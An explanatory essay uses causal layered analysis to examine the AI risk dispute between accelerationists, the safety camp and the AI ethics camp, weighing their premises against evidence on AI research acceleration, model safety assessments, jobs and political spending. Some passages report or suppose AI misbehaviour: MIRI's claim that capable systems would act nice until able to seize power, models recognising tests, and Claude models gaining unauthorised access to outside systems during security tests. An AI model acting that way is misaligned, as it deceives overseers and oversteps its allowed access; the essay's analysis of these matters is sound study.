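# The Worldviews and Metaphors Behind Competing Arguments About AI Risk

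## What is causal layered analysis, and how does it take a dispute apart?

Causal layered analysis (CLA) is a method for examining a public issue at four levels: what people say about it, what causes it, which worldview makes it look like a problem, and which myth or metaphor underlies that worldview. It belongs to futures studies, the academic field concerned with possible, probable and preferable futures. Wahab (2024), in *Two Decades of Causal Layered Analysis*, counted 292 studies that applied it between 2000 and 2022, on subjects from aviation to Islamic banking. CLA is well suited to arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because people look at the same machines and fear opposite things.

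Three camps do most of the arguing. Accelerationists want AI companies to move as fast as they can because they expect rapid scientific progress to solve humanity's great problems. They think restraint does more harm than good, and according to Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, they believe the living owe this speed to future generations. The safety camp fears that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Its members push for research on how to control such systems, and many of them want governments to limit or halt development in the meantime. The AI ethics camp, also known as critical AI scholars, is concerned with the harm AI does now through surveillance, racial bias and exploited labour, and with the unequal power behind that harm. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), its members reject the speculative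 futures that occupy the other two camps.

The safety and ethics camps have argued for years. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) trace the louder phase of the argument to press coverage, open letters and social media posts, and describe it as an apparent conflict. A person can hold both camps' fears without contradiction.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The safety camp's best-known argument is that an unaligned superintelligence might end human history. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which is critical of this argument, summarises it as the view that the possibility of extinction or subjugation dwarfs every other problem,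 and that precautions have to come first because nobody could beat such a system once it existed.

Existential risks may also develop gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" route, an overt AI takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which lesser harms weaken economic and political structures until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. If the accumulative route is real, some of the harms that concern the ethics camp could be early steps towards the catastrophe that concerns the safety camp. The definition of existential risk does not by itself make the two camps opponents.

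### Where the method comes from

The futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah presented causal layered analysis (CLA) in *Poststructuralism as method* in 1998, after several years of trying it out in workshops and courses. Poststructuralism, a movement that began in French philosophy, treats language as helping to make the reality it describes. Purists regard poststructuralism as an anti-method, but Inayatullah wanted to turn it into a method that groups of planners could use.

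Inayatullah took from the French historian of ideas Michel Foucault the idea that every period has its own structures of knowledge, or "epistemes", which determine what people can know and what they can sensibly ask. When a forecaster asks how fast the population will grow, for example, Inayatullah asks why the forecaster counts "population" and not "community" or "people", and why growth rates matter more than levels of consumption. These questions show that somebody chose what to forecast and that the choice may suit some parties better than others, but they don't show that the forecast is wrong.

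The layers themselves come from other thinkers. The futurist Richard Slaughter had sorted the work in his field by depth, and Inayatullah recalls noticing at a 1990 conference in Budapest that this sorting could serve as a method, though Inayatullah (2014) dates the invention to the late 1980s. The Indian philosopher P. R. Sarkar, drawing on Tantra, had described the individual mind as a stack of layers: the body, the conscious mind and three superconscious layers above it. Wahab also names the peace researcher Johan Galtung, whose work on structural violence informed the layer of social causes. Inayatullah's most problematic debt is to Oswald Spengler, the German who wrote *The Decline of the West*, from whom he took the idea that one should see reality as deep or shallow, and not as true or false.

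### The four layers

Population is also the running example for the layers. The litany is the problem as the news presents it, in this case overpopulation. It consists of alarming figures with little to connect them, often exaggerated and often used politically. It tends to leave people feeling helpless, or asking why somebody else doesn't do something.

The layer below it covers social causes, which are economic, political and historical. Examples include rising birth rates, couples' lack of family planning, and medicine that keeps more people alive. Analysts at this layer explain the figures, sometimes dispute them, and examine the interests of the state and other actors. According to Inayatullah, they do not dispute how the issue is framed.

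The worldview layer holds the assumptions that don't depend on who the actors are, such as what a family is for, how much power women have, and whether the trouble is the number of people or how much some of them consume. The problem may disappear at this layer, because someone who takes "go forth and multiply" as a divine instruction can accept every figure in the litany and still see nothing wrong.

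The layer beneath worldview is myth or metaphor, the story or image through which people understand the issue, often without noticing. A planner who pictures people as a statistic will respond differently from one who pictures them as a community or a source of creative talent. Argument fails at this level, and Inayatullah expects images and poems to work better.

The proposed solution and the person who has to carry it out both change as an analyst moves down the layers. Inayatullah also says where work at each layer is typically published.

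| Layer | Where it usually appears | Who has to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | News reports | Somebody else: the government or corporations |
| Social causes | Opinion pages, policy institutes | Partnerships between different groups |
| Worldview | Fringe or peripheral journals | People themselves and voluntary associations |
| Myth or metaphor | The work of artists and mystics | Leaders and artists |

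A seminar with Queensland Advocacy Incorporated, an Australian organisation for people with disabilities, examined the housing of disabled people in institutions. The answer to who should solve the problem changed from layer to layer. At the litany layer, the issue was abuse and neglect, which the state should deal with by prosecuting offenders and building better institutions. At the layer of social causes, participants named the imbalance of power inside the institutions and the anxiety it produced, and the remedy was therapy from professionals. At the worldview layer, the central problem was society's fear of difference, and disabled people, at first seen as victims awaiting rescue, became the ones who could change it, along with their own organisations. The myth was the cyclops, whom others loathe for being fundamentally different. Arguments about AI involve the same choice of who should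 act, since the problem is a matter for engineers only if the fault lies in the engineering rather than in the distribution of power.

The boundaries between the layers are loose. *Patterns of Patterns* (2021), a short outside account of the method, describes an analyst who moves between the layers and privileges none of them. Inayatullah himself thinks that debating exactly what belongs in which layer defeats the purpose. This advice suits a workshop, where the aim is to get people thinking. It suits research less well, because two analysts who sort the same statement into different layers have no agreed way to tell who is right.

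### Bangkok's traffic

The best-known illustration comes from a 1993 workshop on the futures of ecology that UNESCO and the World Futures Studies Federation held in Thailand. Participants discussed traffic in Bangkok. At the litany level, the problem was congestion and the pollution that came with it, and the solution was to hire consultants, particularly local and international transport planners.

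At the layer of social causes, the problem became a shortage of roads. The proposed solution was for Bangkok to build more roads and for its drivers to get mobile phones in the meantime. Scenarios written at this layer would be about where to put the roads and which modelling software to buy.

At the worldview layer, the participants moved from blaming roads to blaming the model of industrial growth that Thailand had followed. They also blamed a big-city outlook, which they argued had come down through colonialism, that the city is better, wealth is in the city, and rural people are idiots. If these are the causes, building more roads will not solve the problem. The participants proposed decentralising the economy so that people could control their livelihoods where they were and would not feel they had to leave. They also proposed valuing local traditions and resisting the belief that West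 is best and bigger is better.

A call for new leadership and new metaphors of what it means to be Thai came last. Inayatullah names only three levels in this case and puts the metaphors at the end of the worldview discussion, but by his own definitions they belong to the fourth level.

### Coming back up

Inayatullah insists that an analyst who has moved from traffic jams to national identity must then return to the traffic jams. Otherwise, he warns, the analysis will be "concerned with better categories and not wiser policies". Someone in Bangkok still has to decide what to build next year, and a new idea of Thai life helps only if it changes that decision, perhaps by sending the transport planners to the provinces.

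His later example, from American medicine, shows the return up through the layers in more detail. The litany is a figure of more than 100,000 deaths a year from medical mistakes. Hospitals that stop there retrain individual doctors. The systemic causes include long working hours, badly designed hospitals and departments that do not communicate. The worldview beneath them is modern medicine's habit of reducing the patient to parts. The deepest layer is the maxim that the doctor is always right, which some patients now answer with "I am an expert of my body". On the way back up, Inayatullah asks whether a new strategy has incentives and fines to change the system, whether the professional culture will shift, whether the strategy has its own metaphor, and whether it has a new litany, a different headline by which people will judge whether things have improved.

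The upward half of the method separates it from ordinary debunking. It is also the half that analysts most easily neglect. Inayatullah lists "paralysis of action" among the method's limits, where people spend their time questioning the problem and never design a policy. An account of the AI dispute that ended with three camps and three myths would not help a legislator decide what to put in a bill.

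### What people say and what is true

A statement in the litany can be true, although the word "litany" sounds dismissive. Metafuture's *CLA Basics*, the introduction on the website that Inayatullah runs with Ivana Milojević, describes the layer as headlines, social media trends and "official but unverified statistics". A statement belongs to the litany if officials and journalists repeat it and few people question it. Many such statements are also empirical claims, meaning that evidence can test them. The 100,000 deaths in Inayatullah's example are litany, but they are also an estimate that researchers can check against hospital records and have argued about for years.

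CLA has no such check. The social-causes layer comes closest, since analysts there question the data as well as explain it, but the method deliberately contains no standard of evidence and no rule for choosing between conflicting explanations. Inayatullah writes, "The issue is less what is the truth but how truth functions." He means who invokes it, how it circulates, and who gains and loses. He says the method's answers are neither right nor wrong, and he expects it to frustrate empiricists, "who insist on being right". This is a drawback of Spengler's preference for depth over truth. Inayatullah does not reject data, and in 2014 he argued that research needs every level, including the tip of the iceberg, but including data is not the same as testing a claim against them.

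The Bangkok case shows why the difference matters, because a deep claim can still be wrong. The deeper diagnoses contain factual claims that the workshop didn't test, even though each layer makes the one above it seem superficial and the road-builders look naive by the end. One such claim is that decentralisation would keep villagers from moving to the capital. The appeal to colonialism needs more argument than it gets, because Thailand was never formally a colony. The second layer's proposal to build roads may have been mistaken too, since new roads in a crowded city often fill with new traffic.

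Warnings are also hard to test. Inayatullah remarks that when a futurist announces that the end is near, people may believe it and act to avert it. A warning that people heed will therefore look false afterwards. To test it fairly, one has to restate it as a claim about what would happen if nobody acted, and then look for evidence on the steps between inaction and the predicted outcome. Much of what the safety camp says about superintelligence is a conditional claim of this kind.

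A study of arguments about AI risk must therefore supply its own test of whether claims are true. For each claim, it has to establish what observation would count against it and whether the evidence so far supports it. The test has to cover all four layers, because worldviews, like headlines, can rest on factual beliefs, such as the belief that free markets spread the gains of growth. Critics of the method have pressed the separate question of whether a claim is any weaker for coming from a worldview.

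### Two neighbouring methods

Researchers have used some related methods to study AI more often than they have used CLA. One such method examines sociotechnical imaginaries, a term from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology. She defines these as visions of a desirable future that a group shares, that institutions have made stable, and that people act out in public. The visions rest on shared ideas of the social life that science and technology can bring about. One entrepreneur's vision does not qualify until institutions take it up and act on it.

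Oldenburg and Papyshev used the concept to compare the same three camps. They read one text for each: *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation; the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, an organisation in the ethics camp. They asked four sets of questions about each text, covering its vision of the future, its picture of the social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much room it leaves for human choice. They conclude that all three camps present the course of technology as fixed in advance, which narrows the range of policies that anyone considers. This conclusion fits poorly with their own reading of the ethics text, which they say treats AI as something people can reshape or refuse. One text is also too little to represent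 a whole camp. But because they apply the same questions to every text, which CLA does not do, a reader can check the answers side by side. Their method does not move from headlines down to metaphors, as CLA does, or show how the expected problem-solver changes along the way.

Critical discourse analysis comes from linguistics, and its best-known figure is Norman Fairclough. It starts with the wording of a text, moves to how people produce and circulate such texts, and ends with the power relations that the wording helps to maintain. An analyst would notice, for instance, that "AI is coming" has no human subject, so nobody appears to be bringing it. This involves closer reading than CLA usually does. Critical discourse analysis does not usually go on to build alternative futures, and neither method tests whether a claim is true.

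### Earlier uses on AI

Researchers have applied CLA to AI several times. *To Augment Human Capacity* (Farrow, 2019), the most ambitious attempt, covers 5,000 years. Elissa Farrow traces AI back to a human drive to extend mental and physical capacity, gain advantage and survive. She combines the layers with Foucault's genealogy, a kind of history that looks for breaks in how people have thought about a subject rather than for steady progress. She argues that war, displacement, ageing populations, protectionism and ecological strain have changed the worldviews beneath AI, and that these have in turn changed the headlines, institutional responses and research priorities. On this account, the worldviews behind AI are products of their time and can change again. The paper does not set present-day camps against one another. In her later work on organisations, *Extending the Participant's Voice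 to Guide Artificial Intelligence Transformation Using Futures Methodology*, Farrow applied the layers to stories that workshop participants had written and drew from them principles for teams that introduce AI at work.

Dufva and Slotte Dufva (2020), in *The itching back of a cyborg*, started with one litany, the computer scientist Andrew Ng's slogan that AI is the new electricity. Under it they found a system in which AI raises growth and welfare, a worldview they called "capitalism on steroids", and the myth of the *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both remedy and poison. They then worked upward from two other myths, a step that other analyses skip. The myth of the eternal cyborg, a human who extends life by merging with machines, led to a litany of AI as the way to the singularity, the point at which self-improving AI outstrips everything else. The myth of an ecosystem in which AI is one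 being among many led to the more modest litany of AI as "one piece of the puzzle". The weak point of the exercise is the worldview. Admirers of Ng's slogan would hardly describe their own outlook as capitalism on steroids, so the label is more a judgment of them than a description.

*Speculative futures of artificial intelligence in education* (Gidiotis, 2026) avoided that trap by starting from what people wrote themselves. Sixty-nine teachers, students and researchers in Swedish higher education submitted short stories about AI in education, and Gidiotis coded each story at all four layers. Four futures recurred: AI as a helpful assistant, a fusion of humans with AI, the displacement of teachers by automation and market logic, and resistance in the form of AI-free spaces. He concludes that debates about AI in education reflect philosophies of education as well as what the technology can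 do. The conclusion is plausible, but asking for fiction was likely to favour it, because people who invent a future reveal what they value and are not asked for evidence.

The layers are loosely defined. *Patterns of Patterns II* (2023) uses them to sort AI techniques: machine learning is the litany, rule-based planners are the system, formal languages for representing knowledge are the worldview, and the hope of artificial general intelligence (AI that can take on any task) is the myth at the core. The arrangement is ingenious, but Farrow and Gidiotis meant very different things by the same words.

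None of these studies covers the dispute between accelerationists, the safety camp and the AI ethics camp, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no published causal layered analysis that does. Wahab's count stops at 2022, before the public dispute peaked. The closest work uses other methods. Besides Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison, *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the tacit assumptions in writing on existential risk, and *Culture in the Code* (2026) offers an anthropological reading in which those who fear AI and those who want to speed it up share one origin story. A layer-by-layer account of the three camps is therefore a reconstruction from their own texts and related studies such as these. The camps' statements are on record, but the worldviews and metaphors assigned to them are interpretations, and members of a camp may fairly object that these don't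 describe them.

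## What do the three camps claim, and which claims can evidence settle?

Most arguments about AI mix premises that evidence can settle with premises that it cannot. Each premise belongs to one of five types. Anyone with the right data can check a current fact. A forecast can't be checked directly until its date, although it often implies something that should happen sooner. Testing a causal claim requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A definition fixes what a word covers. An evaluation states what is good or who owes what to whom, and observation alone cannot settle it, though it can undermine the factual beliefs behind it.

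Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one manifesto for each camp and called the result a snapshot. This section uses the same three texts for a different purpose, to find the premises that each camp's conclusion needs. The numbered premises below are reconstructions, because none of the texts sets out its argument this way.

### The case for speed

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) defends technology in general and treats AI as its most powerful form. His argument for speed has four main premises.

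1. Technology is the only source of growth that never runs out (causal claim). Populations are shrinking and natural resources have limits, so Andreessen thinks lasting growth has to come from new knowledge. Long periods of growth without new technology would count against him.
2. Free markets spread the gains to nearly everyone (causal claim). Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. He adds that productivity raises wages and that free markets guarantee high employment at any level of technology. Falling wages or employment during an AI boom would count against this.
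3. AI will prevent many deaths, from disease, car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire (forecast). Lower death rates where people use AI than in similar places where they don't would count in its favour.
4. Preventing AI from saving those lives is "a form of murder" (evaluation). No observation could settle this, because it depends on whether failing to save someone is as bad as killing them.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that the dangers of AI are too small to outweigh the gains. Andreessen gives no argument for this premise. He lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names for a long "demoralization campaign" and does not estimate the size of either danger.

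A rough calculation shows how much depends on that estimate. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over eight billion. If AI would prevent all those deaths, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would mean losing 60 million lives, or about 0.7% of everyone alive. If the same delay cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points, it would save more lives than were lost, even without counting future generations. Someone who puts the danger at zero should therefore still want speed, while someone who puts it at 10% could reasonably accept years of delay, provided people used the time to make AI safer.

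### The case for a halt

*The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2025, is the most explicit of the three arguments and has five premises.

1. AI will not stop at the human level but will pass quickly to superintelligence (forecast). Computers went from hopeless to unbeatable at the board game Go within about a year, and MIRI expects AI to speed up AI research as well. A long plateau near the level of the best human researchers would count against this.
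2. A superintelligence will pursue its goals persistently (partly a causal claim, partly a definition). MIRI regards solving problems over a long period as "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour. Systems that ran year-long projects and still readily accepted correction would weaken the premise.
3. Today's training methods cannot give a superintelligence the goals its developers intend (causal claim). MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced creatures that like sweets. A method that could install a goal and confirm its presence inside the model would count against this.
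4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have both the motive and the ability to destroy humanity (forecast). Resources and control help with almost any goal, and humans could get in the way. Evidence short of the event itself is indirect, such as whether present systems evade shutdown or take access that nobody gave them.
5. Only an internationally enforced halt can prevent this in time (forecast). Rapid progress on alignment would count against it.

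MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response at "upward of 90%". Nobody can check this estimate against a record of similar events, but it is easy to work out how likely the premises must be to support it. If extinction requires the first four premises all to be true, they must be about 97% likely on average, each given the ones before it, for the chance of extinction to reach 90%. No single premise can be less than 90% likely. MIRI replies that many different paths lead to extinction, so being wrong about one of them would do little to reduce the risk. This reply supports the fourth premise better than the third, because a single reliable method of alignment would make the third false.

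MIRI also argues that any capable system would "lay low and act nice" until it could seize power. This is reasonable, but it means that good behaviour in a test barely counts against MIRI's view, while bad behaviour supports it. Tools that reveal what is happening inside a model would be a fairer test. Some readers share MIRI's fears but dispute how quickly the danger would arrive. In a discussion of *The problem* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that three years of work with near-human AI would make a takeover look about three times less likely.

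### The case for community control

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021, published its *Research philosophy* in 2022. The text consists mostly of commitments about how to do research, such as paying participants and putting a community's needs ahead of publication deadlines. It becomes an argument about AI risk only when combined with beliefs that DAIR states elsewhere.

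1. AI harms people now, and the harms follow from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy it (current fact and causal claim). DAIR calls these harms "real and present". Audits, court records and workers' pay data can test the claim case by case.
2. AI is not inevitable, and its harms are preventable, as DAIR puts it in describing its founding belief (causal claim). It would count in favour of this if bans, redesigns or organised workers reduced a harm, and against it if the harm came back regardless.
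3. AI research leaves out the communities that suffer most from AI, and they know things that researchers miss (current fact and causal claim). One could compare systems that developers built with and without those communities.
4. The needs of these communities should come first, and they should be able to refuse a system (evaluation).

In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *AI Ethics Are in Danger*, DAIR's first full-time employees went further, arguing that organisations whose data practices hurt marginalised communities or the environment should not develop AI with a large effect on social and political life. Someone could accept all of DAIR's factual premises and still reject this conclusion, for example because they think a well-run regulator might protect the same people.

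The three texts also use "AI" to mean different things. DAIR means automated systems already in use, including simple ones. MIRI means a future machine that surpasses humans at everything, and Andreessen means a "universal problem solver". An unfair scheduling program in a warehouse is therefore strong evidence for DAIR's argument but almost no evidence about MIRI's forecast.

### How far AI automates AI research

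MIRI's forecast that AI will rapidly become superintelligent depends heavily on AI speeding up its own development. Andreessen also expects an "intelligence takeoff". By late 2026, AI had begun to speed up its own development.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the completion rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

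The 46% estimate concerns tasks that researchers handed over to AI, so it is not the share of OpenAI's research that AI now does. Researchers may choose tasks they expect an agent to manage, and deciding what to investigate is also a large part of research. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence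 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders largely have to take that 80% on trust. METR thinks much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

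In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates what it would take for AI capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra treats capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithms have to improve three times as fast for this to happen. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Cotra has colleagues on the METR project but did not work on it.

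Better algorithms need both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much effective labour. Easy ideas also run out faster, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. The two figures are close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and nobody has measured whether the square-root relationship holds at this speed.

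Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In the same model, however, each additional automated researcher adds less than the one before when computing power for experiments is scarce. How much of MIRI's first premise is right depends on whether AI labour grows fast enough to overcome these diminishing returns.

Part of the current disagreement is only about a definition. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress is roughly twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from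 Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Better measurement would help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

All of this makes MIRI's feedback loop more credible than it was in 2025. It does not favour MIRI over Andreessen, because both expected the loop. They disagree about what a very capable system would do, so only evidence about that could favour one view over the other.

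### Whether anyone can tell that a model is safe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to answer that question for existing models. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment in all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations. Anthropic lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, or their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as they grow.

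Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They were less persuaded by the safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

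Part of Anthropic's case rests on what its models cannot yet do, and that part may not last, because the company is improving their capabilities about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's list of possible errors supports a modest version of MIRI's third premise, namely that developers cannot yet verify what goals their models have. It doesn't support the claim that the goals are bad, because an assessor's inability to rule out misalignment is evidence about the limits of the assessment tools and very little evidence about the model.

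Real incidents provide a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the fourth case turned up in August. Anthropic found nothing else as severe in a wider search of about 481 million transcripts.

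Four cases in 481 million transcripts can't be read as a rate of misbehaviour, because most of those transcripts probably gave a model no chance to break into anything. The cases are also ambiguous. A member of the safety camp may see capable systems pursuing a task past a boundary they should have noticed, while a member of the ethics camp may see a company and its evaluation partner connecting a hacking tool to the internet by mistake. Both descriptions can be true of the same event, and both are reasons to demand closer supervision of the tests.

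### Growth, jobs and wages

Andreessen's economic premises are his easiest to test, and the evidence so far is mixed. Nordhaus's 2% is an average across many inventions and competing firms in the American economy between 1948 and 2001, so it may not hold for an industry in which a handful of companies own the best models.

The link between productivity and wages has also been looser than Andreessen suggests when he says 300 years of history prove it. In early nineteenth-century Britain, output per worker rose much faster than real wages for several decades. Wages did catch up, which supports him over the long run but would have done little to help workers at the time.

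Few studies have yet measured AI's effect on pay directly, and their results soon go out of date. Researchers have to compare the earnings of workers who use AI with those of similar workers who don't, and by the time the pay records are in, newer systems can do much more. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in the seven months to October 2026, so a wage study that ended in March would reflect weaker agents than October's.

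Andreessen's strongest claim is that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". The principle, from the economist David Ricardo, is that even a party that is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one, because the stronger party's time is limited. MIRI replies that the principle fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading, and points out that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

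A simpler objection involves no takeover. Ricardo's principle implies that some trade will be worthwhile, but not that it will pay enough to live on. If a company can run an AI for ten cents to do an hour of a person's work, it has no reason to pay the person more than ten cents for that hour. Wages stay high only if computing power remains scarce and expensive, or if people want humans in particular to do some work. Both conditions are observable, so this part of the argument depends more on facts about costs and demand than on faith in markets.

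### Harm that has already happened

DAIR's first premise is the best-supported factual claim in the three texts, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a harm exists. Police in the United States have wrongly arrested people after facial-recognition software matched them to a suspect. These arrests also support DAIR's causal claim, since the software made the error but officers chose to rely on it.

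Labour is another of DAIR's main subjects. *Driven Down*, a report DAIR published, argues that workplace technology enables Amazon to steal wages, hide labour and avoid responsibility. DAIR also supported the launch of the Data Labelers Association, through which data workers in Kenya campaign for better conditions and mental health resources. Payroll records could confirm or refute the accusation of wage theft. The Kenyan workers' decision to organise is good evidence that they have grievances, but it doesn't show how many data workers elsewhere share them.

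The wrongful arrests prove that the harm is real but give little evidence of how common it is, since nobody knows how many go unreported or how many the police would have made without the software. A researcher measuring AI's contribution at Amazon would likewise have to separate the technology's effect on pay from what managers would have done anyway. DAIR can argue for prevention without an exact count, but a government needs one to decide which harm to tackle first.

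### Where the claims are compatible

Very few of these premises contradict one another. Facial recognition puts innocent people in jail today, but this isn't evidence that a superintelligence would be harmless, and the possibility of extinction doesn't make a wrongful arrest less serious. Andreessen can also be right that society as a whole gains from a technology while DAIR is right that a group of workers loses by it, because many people can lose even when people gain on average.

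MIRI and DAIR both believe that people can decide not to build an AI system, though their quarrel tends to hide this agreement. MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down the most advanced AI projects. It suggests that an off switch would also help with lesser mishaps, such as a flood of automated misinformation during a health emergency, so someone who sees almost no chance of extinction could still support one.

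The camps actually contradict each other on narrower points. Andreessen says markets are "generative, not exploitative", while DAIR accuses one of the largest companies in the world of using technology to steal wages. Andreessen also believes more technology can solve any material problem, while MIRI thinks more of the current kind of AI will make alignment harder. Evidence bears on both disputes, but the assumptions that make each side's answer seem obvious to it are part of its worldview.

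In practice, the camps disagree mostly about attention, money and law. Oldenburg and Papyshev associate accelerationists with deregulation and the ethics camp with laws such as the European Union's AI Act. They argue that a focus on existential risk moves governance towards speculative long-term dangers and away from action on present ones. Researchers could test this causal claim by tracking research budgets, news coverage and bills before and after a prominent warning about extinction.

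Some laws would serve two camps at once. A duty to report serious incidents would cover both a wrongful arrest and a model that broke into another company's computers. Other laws would serve only one. A ban on training more powerful models would end the project that Andreessen wants to speed up, but it would not affect the facial-recognition software that police already own. Strict rules against discrimination would help the people whom that software misidentifies but do little to delay superintelligence. A legislature with time for only one of these bills has to decide which danger to address first, even if its members accept that both are real.

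## Who gains from each position, and how much should that count?

Companies and investors with money in AI pay to influence which of those bills a legislature takes up. Campaign Legal Center, a group that campaigns against big money in politics, estimates in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections. In causal layered analysis, such interests belong to the layer of social causes. They are easier to document than worldviews because American law requires many donors to disclose their donations.

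### Money for candidates

Most of this money went through two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The figures below come from two Citation Needed pages, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, where the writer Molly White tracks election filings.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, and one federal framework that overrides stricter state laws | Stronger regulation and safeguards |
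| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to the parent nonprofit; its chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on congressional races | $37.6 million | $23.3 million by late October |
| Largest single item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

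Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that regulates the largest AI developers. When he ran for Congress in a Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more on defeating him than on any other race, and almost nothing on defeating anyone else. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, so more than 40% of the money was spent on Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally by defeating Bores.

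Both networks then became cautious. Sledge's analysis, published a few days before the vote, found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in that period, mostly on safe seats. Spending on safe seats hardly affects who wins, but it may earn the goodwill of people who will be in Congress anyway. The most the network spent on a competitive race was about $5 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

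Fundraising totals differ widely because some include promised gifts and others include only what committees have reported. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April, while the committees' filings total $80.8 million. Promised gifts probably explain part of the gap, and not all of them will arrive. Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) reported that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give again. The rest may have gone to Build American AI, a sister nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

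Public First is no more transparent. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, announced in June that it had raised over $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). By February it had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic (Axios, *The AI influence network's power players*, 2026), so the public cannot tell who gave most of the money. Sledge adds that Anthropic gave on the condition that its money not be spent on elections. This condition matters less than it seems, since a gift that pays for a group's other work frees its other donations for campaigning.

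Neither network grew out of the AI ethics camp.

### A company that sells what it warns about

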